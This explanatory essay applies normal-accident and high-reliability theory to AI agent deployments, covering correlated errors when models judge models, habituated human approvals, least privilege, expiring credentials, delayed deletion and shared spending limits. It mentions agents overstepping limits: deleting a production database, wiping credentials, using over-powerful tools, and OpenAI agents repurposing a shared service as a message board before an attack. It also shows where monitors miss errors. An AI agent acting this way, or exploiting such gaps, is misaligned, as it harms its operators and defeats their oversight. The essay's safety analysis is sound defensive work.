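As an example of greater risk-taking, Sagan cites research showing that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He explains the *Challenger* launch in a similar way. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two rubber seals, one as a backup. Four senior managers at the manufacturer had wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. Both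 seals then failed because of the cold.

Better monitoring could likewise lead companies to give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces most requests for approval. Anthropic lists longer unattended work among the check's benefits, and business customers who use it complete about 25 percent more code changes. This may be worthwhile, but the extra work offsets some of the added safety.

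The evidence is weakest for the third danger, greater risk-taking. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found that common-cause failures could make extra guards counterproductive and that shirking wasted some of their effort. Greater risk-taking did not make the extra guards counterproductive, though a simulation can't settle how real managers behave.

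### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using one AI model to check another works best if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. One of their datasets contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

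Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself.

The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a company can't use it to estimate how many errors a second model would miss. For that, the company needs to know how often the models' errors coincide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

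At an error rate of about 8 percent, a second model would repeat roughly 60 percent of the first model's mistakes and catch only about 40 percent. An equally accurate model with independent errors would catch 92 percent.

Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the group was equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

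*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the same formula and found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The group was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. However, the "right" answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, and they disagreed on many of the questions. Some of the shared errors may therefore be different readings of ambiguous questions.

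The correlation also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors in forecasting, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a different set of 62 tasks, where eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. To find out whether models from two suppliers make different mistakes, a company has to test them on the kind of mistake it wants to catch.

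Models with different designs don't necessarily make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically for grading made many of the same errors as ordinary language models.

Weaker models may be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely available ones, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. On these figures, a small model would catch slightly more than half of a leading model's mistakes, which is more than another leading model would. But it would also reject about a third of the leading model's correct answers, and someone would have to deal with those false alarms.

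These studies tested answers and preferences rather than dangerous commands, so the exact figures may not apply to agents. They still suggest that one model's approval of another's work is much weaker evidence than it appears, especially when both models are among the best available.

### People who approve what agents do

People who approve similar requests all day tend to stop reading them. This can weaken human review, even though human reviewers might seem more independent because they don't share an AI model's training.

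The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, is an early example. Mikey Dickerson, who ran the US Digital Service, describes it in an opinion piece for Military Times. The machine often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press "P" to proceed. Most of the messages meant little, so operators got used to restarting the machine many times a day. When software flaws caused real malfunctions, they restarted it as usual, and one operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Six people received overdoses, and three died.

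Agents' requests for approval can become just as routine. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to carry out individual actions. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

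Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The commands were planted, so the test can't show whether the check would block Claude's own mistakes as often, some of which the check might also make.

The wording of a request can make it almost impossible for users to review it carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give users enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the program contains.

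People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes and 3 percent of its individual actions. However, they may reject many plans because they want something different rather than because they see a danger.

Even this kind of review may weaken with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Over the same months, reviewers became less likely to approve changes written by people.

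Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. The reviewers were also far from approving everything.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped reviews when short of time. Their approvals may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust. If a company widens an agent's permissions because users keep approving its requests, it could be treating their inattention as evidence that the agent is safe.

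### When another check lowers the risk

Redundancy can still make accidents less likely. Farnam Street gives the example of a car with two independent brake circuits. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100, and a third circuit reduces it to 1 in 1,000. Real safeguards are rarely this independent, but engineers can make them more independent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* describes reactors in which steam drives some of the emergency pumps and electricity drives others, so losing one source of power doesn't stop them all.

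Separate backups are especially useful because they work whatever caused the damage. If an agent deletes a database, restoring a recent copy can limit the harm to a delay, whether the agent misread an email or used the wrong credential. The agent must not be able to change the copy, and the company has to know that it can restore the data. But a backup can't recall an email or make leaked information private again.

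Suppose a company would have *R* accidents a year without a new check. The check prevents a fraction *c* of them, after allowing for any loss of care elsewhere, and causes *a* new ones. If the company responds by running *k* times as many tasks, the yearly total becomes *k*((1 − *c*)*R* + *a*). The check reduces accidents only if this total is less than *R*.

Suppose a company would have 100 accidents without the check, and the check prevents 40 of them but causes 10 new ones, leaving 70. If the company then runs 50 percent more tasks, it will have 105 accidents, more than it started with, even though each task is safer than before. The extra work may still be worth the risk.

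The fraction *c* depends on what the existing safeguards miss, so it can be very different from the share of dangerous commands the check catches on its own. Anthropic's automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught 6 of those 116, but at their usual rate they would have caught about 16. Adding routine human approval to the automated check would therefore have stopped only about 5 percent of the dangerous commands it missed, and running slightly more tasks would have cancelled the benefit.

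Replacing human approval with the automated check made a much larger difference. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the check did. If real commands are like the planted ones, a company using the check could run almost eight times as many tasks before the same number of dangerous commands got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes important changes to production systems. Careful review of a few important actions may work far better than the routine approvals in the experiment.

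The number of new accidents, *a*, depends largely on the safeguard's own permissions. Software that only reads an agent's records can leak them, but it can't delete a database. If it can also pause the agent, a false alarm may delay useful work, so the pause should leave the systems in a safe state.

A monitor also helps only if people act on its warnings. At Fermi, the sensors gave correct readings, but workers doubted them. OpenAI's responders received an alert about the message board in June and let the evaluation continue.

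Companies can measure much of this in advance, as Bunn proposed for guards. They can mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests in with real requests, then count how many imitations each safeguard catches and how many of those the others miss. They can also practise restoring a backup.

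## Whether redesign and careful organization can prevent system accidents

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the best remedies often remove something from a system, whereas backups, monitors and approvals all add to it. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling are sources of danger, but they reject Perrow's conclusion that these make accidents inevitable. They are just as critical of the researchers who answered Perrow by pointing to organizations with excellent safety records.

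### Leveson's reply to Perrow

Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's case against redundancy, which they consider one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Designers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove complexity that serves no purpose, or separate parts so that they can't disturb one another. Even a small change can prevent a mistake, such as giving two connectors different shapes so that it is hard to join the wrong wires.

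Perrow also argues that nobody can foresee every interaction. Dulac and colleagues reply that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way it could sink. This is a good answer to the claim that severe harm is inevitable, but a weaker answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, because lifeboats don't keep the ship from sinking. The designers also have to foresee how many people the lifeboats must hold.

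Redesign can prevent accidents that more reliable parts would not. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced false signals as they unfolded, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. The designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact. Both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have saved the craft.

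Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow's chart gives whole industries a single position. Two nuclear plants can have very different designs, and spacecraft designers often choose loose coupling, although Perrow puts space missions in the dangerous corner. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' complexity and coupling from how often they had accidents. Judging each design on its own features would avoid this circularity. AI agents in general would then have no fixed place on the chart, and a company could change its own deployment's position by redesigning it.

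Dulac and colleagues claim that simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They give no measurements, but recent studies of agents provide some. The table lists five measures companies can apply to agents.

| Measure | What it does | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Removes permissions the task does not need | Complexity |
| Short-lived credentials | Ends permissions soon after the agent uses them | Complexity |
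| Separated environments | Stops a command meant for one environment from affecting another | Complexity |
| Delayed or reversible deletion | Gives people time to cancel or undo a mistake | Coupling |
| Spending limits | Caps the total loss | Neither property, only the damage |

### Least privilege

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege, which says that programs and users should have only the permissions they need. They also recommended that systems refuse access by default. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), coding agents routinely do the opposite, inheriting the user's files, credentials and network access on installation. The rule has never been easy to follow. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

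One difficulty is working out which permissions a task needs. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, ran agents in resettable simulated systems, took tools away, and checked whether the agents could still finish their tasks. They then grouped similar tasks into roles and gave each role a small set of tools.

In one example, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and report the bug. In 31 percent of runs with full access, it searched the logs from the command line, which can do almost anything on a computer. Past use would therefore suggest that the agent needed the command line. But when the researchers removed that access, the agent read copies of the logs with a more limited tool and still finished the task.

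Across 325 tasks, the average number of tools fell from 45.7 to 9.9. A set of 46 tools can form 1,035 pairs, while a set of 10 can form 45. The agents completed 78.2 percent of tasks with the smaller sets and 79.4 percent with full access, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two older methods, which chose permissions from records of past use, reduced completion to 64.2 and 67.8 percent.

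Luo and colleagues also measured what share of the high-risk tools an attacker could reach after taking control through a single tool. The worst-case share fell from 100 percent to 15.9 percent. When they ignored how the tools were connected, the agents completed almost as many tasks, but the share rose to 27.3 percent. The risk therefore depends on which permissions an agent keeps as well as how many.

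These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations with older models, and they measure exposure to attack rather than the number of accidents. The map of connections also missed seven routes. In each case, an agent had passed on a credential in ordinary language, which the mapping method could not trace. This supports Perrow's view that designers miss some interactions, although far fewer tools were left to interact.

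A new kind of task can require a tool that the agent's role doesn't include. Luo and colleagues' system asked the user to confirm extra access in 6.8 percent of sessions, and they expect more requests when the work changes. Users could then start approving requests routinely.

To apply the rule, Surapani and colleagues recommend limiting what a tool can act on, how much data it returns and how much authority one agent can pass to another, as well as the list of tools. For example, a shop could let its agent refund only the order in the current complaint. EAIR's repair for delegation, which sent the employee's permissions along with the question, also worked this way. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that permissions spread across several agents can combine, so a company also needs to check them together.

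Instructions to use the least powerful tool are a poor substitute for these limits. In the test of eleven models described earlier, six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes training models to use only the authority a task requires. Such training could help, but a limit enforced outside the model still works when the training fails.

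### Credentials that expire

Least privilege also applies to time. An agent may need to write to a database for two minutes, but an ordinary token can let it do so for years. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. An agent that found an old token in a file or log could then not use it. PocketOS would probably have kept its database if the token in the unrelated file had expired.

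Credential expiry removes forgotten connections, so it lowers complexity. It does little to loosen coupling, because an agent with a valid credential can still delete a database in seconds.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which an agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others for short periods. More powerful permissions use up more of a limited budget, and the system blocks dangerous combinations altogether. It also accounts for what the agent has already read. An agent that has read private records still has their contents in its context after its permission to read them expires, so the system could block it from sending messages outside the company. Nobody has yet tested how well this works in practice.

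The service that issues credentials is also a new shared component, so if it fails, every agent that depends on it may stop too. Expired leases caused similar trouble in the AWS outage.

### Separate environments

If staging and production have separate accounts and credentials that don't work in the other environment, a mistake in staging can't reach live data. This gives a deployment more of the segregated subsystems that Perrow associates with linear systems. The separation also has to cover shared services, such as the one that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

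Finished work still has to move from staging to production, and an agent that can move it has a route into production. A company can restrict that route to approved software changes and block commands that delete data. This makes releases slower, and an urgent repair may have to wait for someone with production access.

### Delaying and reversing actions

An agent can make an irreversible mistake on a trivial job. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder. A careful agent deletes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old file containing the only copy of the production credentials. If the system kept deleted files for a week, someone would have time to notice the loss.

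A delay loosens coupling only if it is longer than the time people need to respond. For example, a 48-hour hold on deletions doesn't help if nobody checks them for a week.

It is hard to know which of an agent's actions people can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Their experiments showed that recovery depends on whether the system saved the earlier state and what has changed since. A reviewer using AI rated 148 of the tools and agreed with the original ratings on only 75. A company that relies on such ratings could therefore allow actions that it can't reverse.

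Agents are also poor at recovering from some problems. *UndoBench* (2026) tested what happens when a change succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that tries again may repeat the change, for example by refunding a customer twice. Two models recovered in only 21 and 22 percent of these cases, though the margins of error were wide.

Holding an action is often better than trying to reverse it. *Atomix* (2026) compared ways to stop agents from sending messages when something had gone wrong with the task. Compensating afterwards failed for four of the five kinds of problem, because agents can't take back an email once it is sent. Holding messages until a final check still let all 500 valid ones through. But a version that misclassified the messages skipped the check and sent 60 percent of the invalid ones.

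*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to a whole task. The agent changes a copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in a queue. When the agent finishes, a program checks all the changes and messages together, then either releases or discards them. A single command to clear a folder may look routine, but the program can count how many files would be lost before the deletion takes effect.

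The researchers built 45 risky workflows, and Cordon stopped all 45 before they did any harm. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14, detected five too late and missed the other 26. When Cordon was set to approve tasks, they took about 22 percent longer, including the time spent waiting for approvals. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did as well with Cordon as without it. The perfect score is less impressive because the workflows covered five kinds of risk that the researchers already knew about. Cordon also can't hold back the effects of tools that bypass it.

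Delays can create interactions too. Suppose a shop holds every cancellation for an hour in case the agent has made a mistake. During that hour, the warehouse may ship an order that the customer thinks is cancelled. The shop could avoid this by holding the shipment as well, but then genuine orders might be late.

### Limits on total losses

A spending limit works whatever caused the trouble, but a limit on each agent may not protect the company. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. When a sudden price rise prompted many agents to buy at once, each stayed within its own limit, but together they exceeded the company's limit by an average factor of 2.4. With 1,000 agents, they exceeded it by a factor of 48.

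Mohammadi then added a budget shared by all the agents. Before each purchase, a program reserved an amount to cover the likely loss and refused the purchase if the total would be too high. The 50 agents stayed within the company's limit in all 300 runs. The budget allowed all the routine purchases before the price rise but only 14 percent of those during it. The rest had to wait until the budget was renewed.

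Stopping the agents after losses had reached the limit was less effective. Losses exceeded the limit by 3 percent even with instant information, and reached 2.2 times the limit when reporting was delayed. This is a small example of Perrow's problem of tight coupling, since the purchases had already gone through by the time anyone could respond.

The shared budget requires an estimate of how much the company could lose on each purchase, though not a prediction of why agents will buy at once. The agents exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs when the program's estimate was half the correct amount, and in 59 percent when the event that prompted the purchases also made the money harder to recover. Even a general limit can therefore fail if a surprise makes each loss larger than expected.

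All these studies used simulations or prepared tests. They provide good evidence that companies can remove many permissions and delay many actions while agents still do most of their work. They can't show how many severe accidents the measures would prevent in a real company.

### High reliability organizations

Careful people might be able to run a dangerous system safely without the effort of redesigning it. After Perrow's book appeared, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organizations that seemed to do this, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high reliability organizations. The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later identified five habits that these organizations share. Their members worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let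 the people who know most about a problem decide what to do.

These organizations also use redundancy. On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Leveson and colleagues accept that redundancy can protect against one person's mistake in a loosely coupled system, but they doubt that it would prevent accidents caused by the design itself.

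Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization would pass this test, because a hazardous activity could go wrong every second. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds makes more than 17,000 calls a day. If each call could cause a disaster, the agent would qualify as highly reliable after two days without one. A better measure is the number of accidents per unit of activity, and Dulac and colleagues say aircraft carrier landings are relatively dangerous by that measure.

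Scott Sagan tested both theories on nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He found many near misses in the handling of US weapons. Although no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, he concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than the optimists'.

Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses could show either how lucky people had been or how well the safeguards worked. One way to tell is to ask what kept each near miss from becoming an accident. A near miss is evidence of good design if a safeguard worked as planned, but better evidence of luck if someone happened to notice the problem. Companies could ask the same question whenever an agent nearly causes an accident.

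### Why air traffic control is safe

Leveson's main objection is that the organizations in these studies did not run the kind of system Perrow worried about. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors and limited how one sector can affect another. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. The aircraft carriers were also operating in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft in poor conditions.

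If this is right, the safety of air traffic control supports Perrow's theory, which predicts few system accidents where coupling is loose. It also supports the case for redesign, but it can't show that good habits alone would protect a system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

Another problem is that the researchers selected organizations with good records and then looked for what those organizations had in common. Without comparing them with organizations that had poor records, the researchers could not tell whether the shared habits explained the good records.

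The organizations also knew their technology unusually well. Air traffic control had changed little in 30 years, and aircraft carriers had adopted improvements slowly over nearly 75 years. AI models change much faster. In Xie and colleagues' test of paired skills, GPT-5.5 caused harm far more often than GPT-5.4, so a company's experience with one model may not reliably predict how the next will behave.

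### What companies running agents could copy

The habit of worrying about small failures should transfer well to AI agents. A company could investigate whenever an agent uses a credential that nobody expected it to have, even if the task succeeds. Suppliers could investigate customers' complaints in the same way. Railway might have prevented the PocketOS deletion by acting promptly on the earlier customer's report.

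Companies could also let any employee stop an agent. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because the sailor can only change the situation to one that is almost always safe. The same decision can be dangerous at a busy airport, where pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway.

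Stopping an agent can be dangerous for similar reasons. If it stops halfway through moving customers' accounts, some customers may have two accounts and others none. A company has to design the task so that the agent can stop safely at any point, for example by keeping the old accounts until all the new ones are ready. The company can then let employees stop the agent even if they don't understand the whole system.

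Making safety the first priority is harder to copy. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, but most companies have a main purpose other than safety. Leveson and colleagues describe a screensaver that NASA gave its space shuttle employees before the loss of the *Columbia*, which counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. It emphasized the schedule regardless of what managers said about safety.

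### Central control or local judgment

Perrow thinks that no organization can fully meet the needs of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so operators need a fixed response that somebody in authority has worked out in advance. Complexity makes it impossible to work out every response in advance, so the people closest to the trouble need the freedom to investigate and improvise. The system therefore needs both central control and local judgment, but each gets in the way of the other.

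Three Mile Island shows why system accidents are hard to prevent. Neither the original rule about emergency water nor its replacement suited every accident, but crews also had little time to work out their own response.

Leveson and colleagues agree that local decisions can be dangerous when the person making them sees only part of the system. They suggest training people in standard emergency responses or separating the system's parts so that a local decision has only local effects. Separation reduces the danger because people no longer need to understand the whole system before they act.

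Mohammadi's shared budget works similarly. The company sets one central limit, and each agent decides what to buy within it. This works for money because the program needs only a running total. The risk of a misleading email or a private detail on a website would be much harder to express as a number.

### One agent that sees everything

Some people might hope that AI could solve Perrow's dilemma. An agent that could see every system might combine the benefits of central control and local judgment by responding within seconds and adapting to circumstances. It could also connect warnings that people in different departments see separately. At OpenAI, for example, several groups each knew part of what the agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face.

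The first difficulty is that an agent can see every system's data and still misunderstand the situation. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine does the right thing for the world its model describes but can't tell when the real world is different. An agent monitoring Three Mile Island could have read every instrument and still believed that the relief valve had closed.

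Woods also summarizes a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes hid the faults of other automated systems or overrode crews that were trying to correct a problem. Connections between systems could also make backups fail together and spread failures that would otherwise have stayed isolated. The study covered only flights on which something had gone wrong, so it can't measure how often automation prevented trouble, but it shows that another layer of automation can make a problem harder for people to understand.

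An agent that oversees other agents would need wide permissions to act on what it saw. It would then be connected to more systems than any other agent in the company, and could spread one mistake to all of them. If it used the same model as the agents it supervised, it might make the same mistakes they do.

A company could avoid some of this danger by letting the agent read widely but giving it power only to pause work that is safe to interrupt, much like the sailor's authority to abort a landing. The agent could still leak what it read or cause delays by raising false alarms, and people would have to decide how to repair the problem. Such an agent might help people understand a complex system sooner, but the company would still need to loosen the coupling. No study described here has tested whether one agent can provide both central control and local judgment.

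### Abandon, scale back or redesign

Perrow says society can abandon dangerous systems whose risks outweigh any reasonable benefit, scale back others, and redesign those that people can make safe enough. Dulac and colleagues think it is too pessimistic to rule out building complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be extremely serious. But they agree that engineers alone can't decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is partly a moral and political question.

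The choice is easier for agents than for nuclear plants, because a company can make it separately for each permission without giving up agents altogether. It could rule out letting any agent delete both a database and all its backups, since few tasks could justify the risk. It could scale back an agent's access to payments by letting it prepare refunds for an employee to send. It could redesign file storage so that the agent can delete files but people have a week to restore them.

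Perrow doubts that organizations will choose the safer design, because they are under pressure to be efficient and keep up production. Leveson and colleagues agree that loosely coupled systems are often less efficient. Babcock and Wilcox, for example, accepted a reactor design that left less time to respond in exchange for a commercial advantage. NASA had to justify the cost of the space shuttle by flying more missions, which left less time for maintenance and testing.

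The same pressure applies to agents. A broad, permanent token spares an administrator repeated requests, and an agent that acts at once finishes sooner than one that waits for a check. The studies of agents suggest that removing unnecessary tools only slightly reduces the work completed, so production pressure is a weak excuse for leaving them in place. The drawbacks of delays and shared limits are more visible. In Mohammadi's simulation, the budget blocked most purchases during the price rise, when buying quickly was most valuable to the company. A manager would see those lost purchases immediately, but might never know whether the budget had prevented a severe loss.
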